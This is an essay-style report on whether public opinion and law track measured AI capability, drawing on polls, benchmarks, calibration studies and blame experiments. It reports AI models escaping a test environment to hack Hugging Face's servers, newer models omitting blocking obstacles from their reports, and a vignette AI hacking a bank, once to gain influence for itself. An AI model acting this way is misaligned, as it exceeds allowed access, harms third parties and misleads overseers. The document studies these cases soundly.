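# Do public and legal attributions of AI agency track what models can do?

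## What it means for a judgement about AI to track what AI can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, hold conversations, make pictures, prove theorems and drive cars. People who deal with these systems often describe them as they would a person, saying that a system wanted something, created something or was at fault. Others reject such words and speak only of tools and the companies behind them. Courts and legislatures have to settle some of these questions whether or not philosophers and engineers agree. Researchers measure what AI systems can do, and the results change from month to month, so we can check whether people's judgements change as the results do.

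In July 2026, commentators disagreed about whether AI models had carried out a hack on their own. During a test of hacking ability, models from the AI developer OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that switching off safeguards is "a human decision" and that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some of the blame away from the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, arguing that a model's outputs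 reflect no independent intent, knowledge or agency, and that investigators should start from what the company's managers decided.

These people barely disagree about the sequence of events. Shea-Blymyer was talking about how the individual steps came about, and Cools about who should answer for them, so both could be right. Much of the public argument about AI agency is similar, with people largely agreeing on what happened but addressing different questions.

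### Terms

An attribution is a judgement that a system has some property, such as intention, creativity or responsibility. Capability is what a system succeeds in doing under stated test conditions, and propensity is how often it does something when it is free to. For the July test, OpenAI loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks so that it could see the models' full capabilities, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such a test can measure the models' capability with the safeguards loosened, but not their propensity to break into a company's servers in ordinary use.

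Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its goal and the means of achieving it without a human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, use three levels: a person specifies both the goal and the means, a person specifies the goal and the AI selects the means, or the AI selects both. A system can be highly capable with little autonomy, or highly autonomous with little capability. For example, a chess program plays superbly but doesn't choose its goal, while an agent left in sole charge of a shop may bankrupt it.

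An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Calling it an agent doesn't imply that it has a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) prefer "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design. Using their term means accepting that the system can act, without deciding whether it has intentions or moral responsibility.

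An attribution tracks a capability if it rises and falls with that capability and is not affected by irrelevant cues. Over-attribution means crediting a system with more than the evidence supports, and under-attribution means crediting it with less.

### Evidence for intention, creativity and responsibility

Each of these attributions needs different evidence. Useful evidence about intention comes from changing the circumstances. If an engineer blocks one route to an outcome and the system finds another, that supports the view that the system was directed at the outcome. It counts against that view if the behaviour disappears after a trivial rewording of the instruction.

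To assess an AI's creativity, one can compare its product with what existed before, judge the product's quality by the standards of its field, and work out how much of it came from the person who gave the instructions. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct and search the literature to see whether it is new. A poem is harder to assess because its quality rests on readers' opinions, which may depend on who readers think wrote it.

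Responsibility is only partly a matter of evidence, because even with a full account of a system's abilities, a community would still have to decide whom it should hold to account. Whether a system could have foreseen a harm, or can adjust its conduct in response to reasons, is a difficult factual question. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the capacity to weigh morally relevant considerations and judge fittingly, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's conduct. A high score on a test of ethical dilemmas is at most evidence of competence.

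### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it makes sense to describe a machine as wanting or believing something. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the machine's physical state through its circuits (the physical stance), but this would be hopeless in practice. The player could follow the program's instructions, assuming that everything functions as designed (the design stance), but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of winning and the program's information about the position (the intentional stance). Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs, and the calculation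 is the same whether the player speaks of beliefs or of an information store.

Ten years later, Dennett spelled out the procedure in *True Believers* (1981). One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett now also made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a pragmatic strategy without metaphysical implications, which fits the 1971 paper better than the later one.

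The intentional stance deserves to be taken seriously where it yields predictions that one could not otherwise get. This criterion answers the objection that the stance works on anything. Dennett noted that a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but he replied that this prediction adds nothing, since everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. Anyone can choose to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact.

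Shea-Blymyer gave an intentional explanation of the July intrusion, saying that the agent looked for whoever would have the answers to its test. If sound, this explanation supports attributing to the agent the goal of getting the answers, but not malice. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this distinction in Stokel-Walker's article, where he accepted "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended but not for a model with malicious goals of its own. However, Shea-Blymyer's explanation came after the event, and an explanation fitted to known behaviour runs the same risk as the lectern example. A successful prediction about a new situation would be better evidence, though it would not entirely refute Nguyen and colleagues. Part of their point is that people at OpenAI set the goals, and a goal can predict behaviour wherever it came from.

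The strategy is also harder to apply to language models, the systems trained on text that underlie today's chatbots and agents, than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why. With an animal, an observer can assume a few drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's drives are as uncertain as its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In plain conversation, the model's only actions are utterances, so when two of them contradict each other, the observer has no other behaviour to help decide between them.

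*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to these models helps to predict them, and proposes one. Researchers ask a model several different questions about the same case, then use a statistical procedure to infer from its answers a single number for how strongly it "believes" something. If the model acts as if it held a belief, that number should be enough to reconstruct its individual answers fairly well. If the number is not enough, attributing a belief to the model has not helped to predict its answers.

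### Mind perception

Dennett's account concerns when an attribution is warranted, whereas psychologists have studied what leads people to make one. Mind perception is the degree to which people see a thing as able to act and plan (agency) and to feel (experience). These two dimensions come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a study based on 2,399 completed online surveys. Respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, including an infant, an adult man, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

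The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings. Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. Agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought, accounted for only 8%, but it was closely related to judgements about punishment. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, correlating at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. These correlations suggest that people would become readier to punish a machine if they came to see it as able to plan, and readier to protect it if they came to see it as able to suffer. However, only one of the thirteen characters was a machine, so the study is weak evidence about machines.

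Gray and colleagues found that people saw the robot as having moderate agency and low experience, according to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* places chatbots such as ChatGPT at similar levels on both.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, questioned whether the two dimensions, agency and experience, describe how people think about minds. They objected that asking respondents to compare many beings on one capacity shows how they rank the beings, not which capacities they think belong together. In most of their own studies, each participant instead rated a single being, often a beetle or a robot, on forty capacities. The ratings formed three clusters, which they called body, heart and mind. When they used the original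 method, they found agency and experience again, so both results seem to be sound answers to different questions. "Having intentions" belonged about equally to all three clusters, so a participant who denies that a chatbot has intentions may be denying that it has bodily needs or feelings, not that it pursues goals.

None of these ratings is evidence about the machine itself. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* separates how humans experience a system from what the system is.

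### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money and the agent hacks bank accounts to do it. Courts usually start with the "but-for" test for causation, under which a party's contribution is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. Here the user, the agent and the model's developer may all count as causes.

Blame is a judgement of fault. When people assign it, they consider not only who caused the harm but also what each party intended and whether that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The user who made an innocent request is a cause of the loss but may deserve little blame. Carro and Lagnado used this story in their experiments and asked participants to rate causality, blame and foreseeability on separate scales from 0 to 100, so that the ratings could differ.

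Liability is a legal consequence, such as a duty to pay damages, and it can exist without blame. For example, an employer may have to pay when its driver carelessly injures a pedestrian, even if the employer did nothing wrong. People may also blame someone who walks past a stranger in danger, though many legal systems impose no general duty to rescue. Most crimes also require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. A survey in which people blame an AI agent therefore does not show that they want it to be liable, or that any court could hold it liable.

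### Three tests of tracking

The accuracy test applies when people state a belief about performance. If someone thinks a system can complete 30% of a set of tasks and it completes 80%, the belief is 50 percentage points too low. The belief and the result must concern the same tasks, system and date. The date matters because a belief that was right in spring may be badly wrong by autumn.

The sensitivity test is for attributions, including blame, that have no such unit. Researchers change the system's capability or autonomy, hold the rest of the story fixed, and see whether the rating changes. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, average blame for the AI rose from 47.4 when the user had specified the hacking to 73.7 when the AI chose that method itself. Increasing its autonomy further, by having it set the goal as well, did not raise blame again (73.2).

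The cue test instead keeps the system the same and changes something irrelevant, such as its name, its label or the outcome. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an effect of an irrelevant cue, since calling a model a companion does not change the model. Describing one property of an AI can also change how people judge another. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 participants and found that describing an AI as sentient, meaning able to sense and feel, also made people see it as more autonomous. Describing an AI as autonomous had a weaker effect on how sentient people thought it was.

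Whether a cue is relevant depends on the judgement being made. Bad luck after a decision is not evidence of what the system could do, so it should not change a rating of its ability, but it properly affects how much compensation a victim receives.

An invented example shows how the tests differ. System A succeeds on 20% of a set of tasks and system B on 80%. Each causes the same harm in the same story, and fifty people rate each system's blame from 0 to 100. The averages are 70 for A and 72 for B. B's success rate is 60 percentage points higher than A's and its average blame rating is 2 points higher, or one point of blame for every 30 percentage points of success.

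Chance could easily produce a difference this small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 24, about what Carro and Lagnado found in a sample of fifty, the standard error of the difference is 24 × √(2/50), or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −7.5 to 11.5. The ratings are insensitive to this difference in capability, since the data are compatible with no effect and rule out a large one, such as the 26-point rise that Carro and Lagnado found for autonomy.

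It does not follow that 70 is too high for system A. Blame ratings and success rates are on different scales, so subtracting A's 20% success rate from its blame rating of 70 does not give 50 points of excess blame. If the researchers used easier tasks, A might succeed on 60% of them while the harm and the blame stayed the same. If the participants were harsher and added 15 points to every rating, the ratings would be 85 and 87, and the difference would still be 2. If the participants had instead predicted that A would succeed on 70% of the tasks, they would have been wrong by 50 percentage points, because a predicted success rate and an actual one are on the same scale.

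Whether blame should rise or fall with an AI system's capability itself needs an argument. One might blame the more capable system more, because it had the means to avoid the harm, or less, because its failure looks like an accident. Blame ratings that stay the same regardless of capability fit neither view, but they would fit a third, that capability has no bearing on blame. Anyone who holds that view will not see such ratings as an error.

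### Why responsibility need not follow capability

Legislators and judges often have good reason to hold something close to that third view. They assign responsibility partly to deter harm and partly to compensate victims, and both aims lead them to the people and companies around a system: the developer, the deployer who puts the model to work in a product or organisation, and the user who gives it a task. These parties can take precautions, buy insurance and pay damages. An AI system owns nothing and lacks legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties and to be sued in one's own name, so a judgement against the system alone would leave the victim unpaid.

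A rule that makes a company pay for any harm its agent causes, however capable or autonomous the agent is, will fail the sensitivity test by design. It is better to judge such a rule by whether companies take more care under it and whether victims recover their losses.

Capability can still affect the answers. A developer that has watched its models escape from one test environment will find it harder to call the next escape unforeseeable. If agents began to cause harms that no affordable precaution could prevent, making the developer pay would still compensate the victims, but it would no longer lead the developer to take much more care, unless it persuaded the developer not to release the agent at all.

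## What people believe AI can do, compared with test results

The accuracy test requires knowing how often people expect an AI system to succeed at a set of tasks. Pollsters rarely ask for this number. They usually ask whether AI is better or worse than people, so it is unclear which AI, people and tasks respondents have in mind.

### Opinion polls

In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with humans at answering three kinds of question. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. The margin of error was about 4 percentage points, so AI's narrow lead in complex reasoning could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that.

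On all three kinds of question, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to rate AI above humans. Heavy users may have learned from experience what the systems can do, or people who already thought highly of AI may have been more likely to start using it. A single poll can't separate these explanations.

YouGov also asked about thinking in general, and 33% said AI was better than the average person while 29% said it was worse, a lead of 4 points. The lead was 1 point over the average college professor, 45 over the average toddler, 13 over Democrats and 15 over Republicans. The leads over Democrats and Republicans were largely due to supporters of each party rating the other party's thinking poorly. The AI was the same in every comparison, so these differences reflect opinions about people. Some respondents may also believe that machines don't think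 at all and could answer "worse" whatever the test scores were.

An earlier YouGov poll (2026), from the spring, asked about trust instead. Of 1,099 adult citizens, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas and 23% to make ethical decisions. Respondents again had more confidence in AI's facts than in its creativity. Trust in its ethics depends on more than its perceived ability.

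What people say about AI doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but the actual rate of use was 54%. Stated and actual rates differed significantly on eight of twelve easy tasks and three of twelve difficult ones. A poll that finds low trust in AI therefore doesn't show that people avoid using it.

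### Beliefs about how chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about chatbots and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots answer questions by writing text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it receives a question, only 28% chose the best answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each reply.

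Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the best answer and 44% choosing the database. About half of all respondents (51%) understood that chatbots can make things up, and non-users were slightly more likely to know this than users (52% against 49%). Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works, so heavy users may not have given higher ratings in YouGov's poll because they understood chatbots better.

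Mishra suspects that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much, since a database would hold checked facts. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure whether people who held the belief trusted the answers more. The belief is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, although the model still composes the text. Knowing how a language model produces text also doesn't tell people how capable it is. "It only guesses the next word" is a fair description of the process, but a person who concludes from it that such a model can't solve a hard mathematical problem will be wrong.

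### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, contains extremely difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

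The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. Its score is the share of projects in which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Someone who still relied on the 2025 figure would be too low by almost 39 percentage points.

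In the same comparison by Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. It fails about four out of five freelance projects, even though it solves nearly all the problems on one of the hardest mathematics tests.

Several differences between the tests help explain this. A FrontierMath problem includes everything the solver needs and has one correct answer, whereas a client's brief may leave much unsaid and the result must satisfy a person. A project can also fail on any one of many requirements, so a system that is good at nearly every part of a job can still fail most of the time. For example, if a project has twenty requirements and a system has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all twenty only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

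The pattern is similar in software. In FrontierCode 2.0, the coding company Cognition grades changes to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

Whether YouGov's respondents were right about complex reasoning depends on what they had in mind. Those who rated AI below humans were badly wrong if they were thinking of self-contained mathematical problems, but they had a good case if they were thinking of whole projects and comparing AI with professionals, since even the best model fails more than half the time. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that how much a larger model improves success depends on the task and the workflow around the system, and that people can misjudge this in either direction.

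YouGov's creativity question is even harder to score, because there is no agreed test of creativity comparable to checking whether an answer is correct (see the section on poems and pictures).

### Confidence in a single answer

Readers have to judge from the text whether a particular answer is correct, because a success rate across many tasks does not show this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with the model's own.

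For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability that a language model assigned to its chosen option as the model's confidence. For short answers to trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots do not normally display these numbers. The two main experiments had 301 participants, all US residents. They saw only the question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Each participant judged forty answers from one of three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

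The researchers measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely readers' confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If readers are on average 80% sure of a group of answers and half of those answers are correct, their confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its score is the probability that readers gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

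The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59 for the same models, only a little better than guessing. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by being overconfident. Most of the useful information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were wrong did not reach readers.

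In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation said "I am not sure" and more confident when it said "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them spot errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the model's answer and stated confidence.

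Steyvers and colleagues then checked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by selecting the ratings in which a hesitant explanation had happened to go with low model confidence, or a firm one with high confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

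The experiments probably overstate how overconfident people are in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers used to a higher success rate would expect too much. The choice of questions explains the gap in discrimination less well, because readers and models faced the same questions.

All three models are now old, and the gap may be a different size for current ones. But a system's text may still not reveal where it has failed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. A user is unlikely to notice such an omission from the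 wording of a model's report.

Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier result in which online workers without specialist knowledge answered 35% of similar multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly, on a selection that included many that were difficult for it. If an early chatbot model did better than ordinary people on such questions, the 18% who rated today's AI below humans in response to YouGov's question about facts probably underestimate it, unless they were comparing it with experts.

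### From one answer to the next

People also use the answers they have seen to guess how a system will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples this way, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles.

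For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a system's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimates, the changes followed a pattern that a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise their belief after a wrong answer (a probability of 0.46) than after a correct one (0.32). A wrong answer to an easy question also greatly lowered people's estimate of the system's chances on a hard one, while a correct answer to an easy question raised it only slightly.

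Someone who fails at basic arithmetic will usually fail at economics too, so a person's performance on one task helps predict their performance on another. This works less well for language models. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about disposable income and saving but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. Participants who saw the correct answer in such a pair became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

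Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may reasonably give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong, while a user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic gets no errors.

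To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the performance of eight models. For each question they calculated

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. A larger *α* represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 1 this threshold is 50%, and with *α* = 99 it is 99%.

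GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high. One reason is that a better model gets the first question right more often, and a correct answer raises people's confidence in the next one, even when the model will get it wrong.

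However, the result is weaker than it sounds, partly because all eight scores at the 99% threshold lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The score also gives so much weight to wrong answers that it is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model fails, and it depends little on how many questions the model fails. Suppose that one model fails 40 questions out of 100 and people give each of its answers, right or wrong, a 60% chance of being correct. A better model fails only 10, and people give each of its answers a 65% chance. With *α* = 99, the first model scores about 0.40 and the better one 0.375. But if people relied on 60% of the first model's answers and 65% of the second's, regardless of which were right, they would rely on about 24 wrong answers from the first and only 6 or 7 from the second. GPT-4's low score shows that people had slightly more misplaced confidence per failure,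 but GPT-4 could still have failed fewer questions overall.

The models in this study are even further from today's than those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Vafa and colleagues expected people's way of generalising to change as they learned more about AI, and recommended collecting new examples over time. The 2026 test scores suggest that the same way of generalising would still mislead people, since anyone who inferred from GPT-6 Astra's performance in mathematics that it could handle most freelance projects would be far too optimistic.

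*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also make the opposite mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned away from a computer forecaster after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A single visible success or mistake can lead people to attribute too much or too little ability to AI.

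### Forecasts of progress

Forecasts test accuracy most strictly because the forecaster commits to a number and a date. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

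| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software written in Python | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
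| FrontierMath | Extremely difficult mathematical problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores were soon outdated, as OpenAI's o3 model raised the best result to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The organisers updated the survey some weeks after it opened. The forecasts were still good, given how far the scores moved in a year. The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low by 20 percentage points for Cybench and by almost 13 for OSWorld, and too high only for SWE-bench Verified. That last error is hard to interpret because OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, and that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises them (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

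The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the developer of Grok) to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that $6.4 billion would have been a better one, but even if revenue had tripled from there, as the more optimistic forecasters assumed, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue is related to capability, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly companies adopt AI.

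Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored different groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

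In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is weaker evidence than a scored forecast, since people may misremember what they expected. Longer-range predictions can't be scored yet. When YouGov asked Americans how AI would compare with professionals in a decade, 57% expected it to be better at translating languages and 32% at diagnosing medical conditions.

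### What people want from government

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on society, but this often-cited gap doesn't show that the public thinks AI is less capable. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in early 2026 what impact they expected AI to have, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% did for the economy and 17% for mental health and well-being. Someone can answer such a question pessimistically because they think AI will be very capable. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, feared for his job because he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

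The same caution applies to polls about regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said this about protecting workers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

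These are opinions about what should happen, and they can stay the same while the technology changes. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view, almost the same share as in September, although the best models improved greatly in between. The two polls are not exactly comparable because only Pew's offered "not sure" as an answer. A person who found the pace too fast in February had no reason to change their mind when it continued.

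People can trust a single AI answer too much while underestimating AI's overall progress, which makes policy difficult because correcting one mistake can worsen the other. A campaign warning about facts invented by AI may lead people to check answers more carefully, but it may also persuade them that AI is too weak to need much regulation. Publicity about record test scores could correct that impression but lead the same people to stop checking.

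Errors about single answers and errors about overall progress are better treated separately. Developers could match the wording of each answer to the model's confidence, which improved readers' judgement in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis. Legislators could tie rules to tests repeated every few months on tasks close to the use they want to regulate. A rule written in October 2025 on the assumption that agents fail at nearly all freelance work would have rested on good evidence at the time but been out of date a year later.

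A person who approves an AI system's work has little control over it if they can't tell when it is wrong. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who had only the model's text to go on, could barely tell. A law that requires human approval would therefore also need to ensure that the person has the means to check the work, such as access to the sources, enough time and relevant expertise.

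## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI agent does harm

When an AI agent causes harm, the person who gave it the task, the company that built it and the agent itself may all have contributed. Psychologists mostly use vignette studies to learn whom people blame. Participants read a short story and rate those involved. Different groups read different versions, so researchers can see whether one change, such as who decided to break the law, alters the ratings. Vignettes are therefore well suited to the sensitivity and cue tests.

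### The bank-hacking story

Carro and Lagnado used versions of their bank-hacking story in five studies. In the basic version, an ordinary user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and its hacking causes millions of dollars in losses. They recruited UK and US participants through the online platform Prolific. Participants rated each party's causality, blame and foreseeability from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so a participant could give full blame to everybody or to nobody.

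In Study 1, 50 people read this story. On average, they blamed the AI more (78) than Henry (45). They also saw the AI as more of a cause (80 against 42) and as better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38). They thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without Henry (38).

Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy, 18% to rule-breaking and only 6% to capability. None of the five studies varied how capable the AI was, so they test whether blame follows autonomy rather than capability.

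The other four studies varied who decided what, swapped the roles of Henry and the AI, added a negligent developer, and split the AI into two parts. The average blame ratings were:

| Study | Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | Henry orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | – |
| 2 | Henry asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
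| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3 | AI orders Henry to hack | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | AI asks for money, Henry chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| 4 | Henry orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | Henry asks for money, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | Henry orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
| 5 | Henry asks for money, AI has two parts | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |

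### Why the AI's blame stopped rising

Study 2 had just over 50 people for each of its three stories. In the story where the AI also chooses the goal, Henry only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence in society and hacks the bank for that reason.

The AI's blame rose 26 points when it chose the means, but didn't rise again when it also chose the goal. Yet an AI that seeks power for itself poses a very different problem for its overseers than one that takes an illegal shortcut. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the second change runs from about −12 to 11 points, so the study rules out a second rise as large as the first but could have missed a small one.

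A ceiling effect might explain this, even though the AI's average rating of 73 left room for more blame and participants in Study 3 gave 94 to a person who made the same choice. The standard deviation was about 30, so many participants may already have given the AI the maximum of 100, while others, who think no machine deserves blame, may have given it very little whatever it did. Neither group would have raised its ratings for the more autonomous AI. Carro and Lagnado have published the individual ratings, which could show whether this happened.

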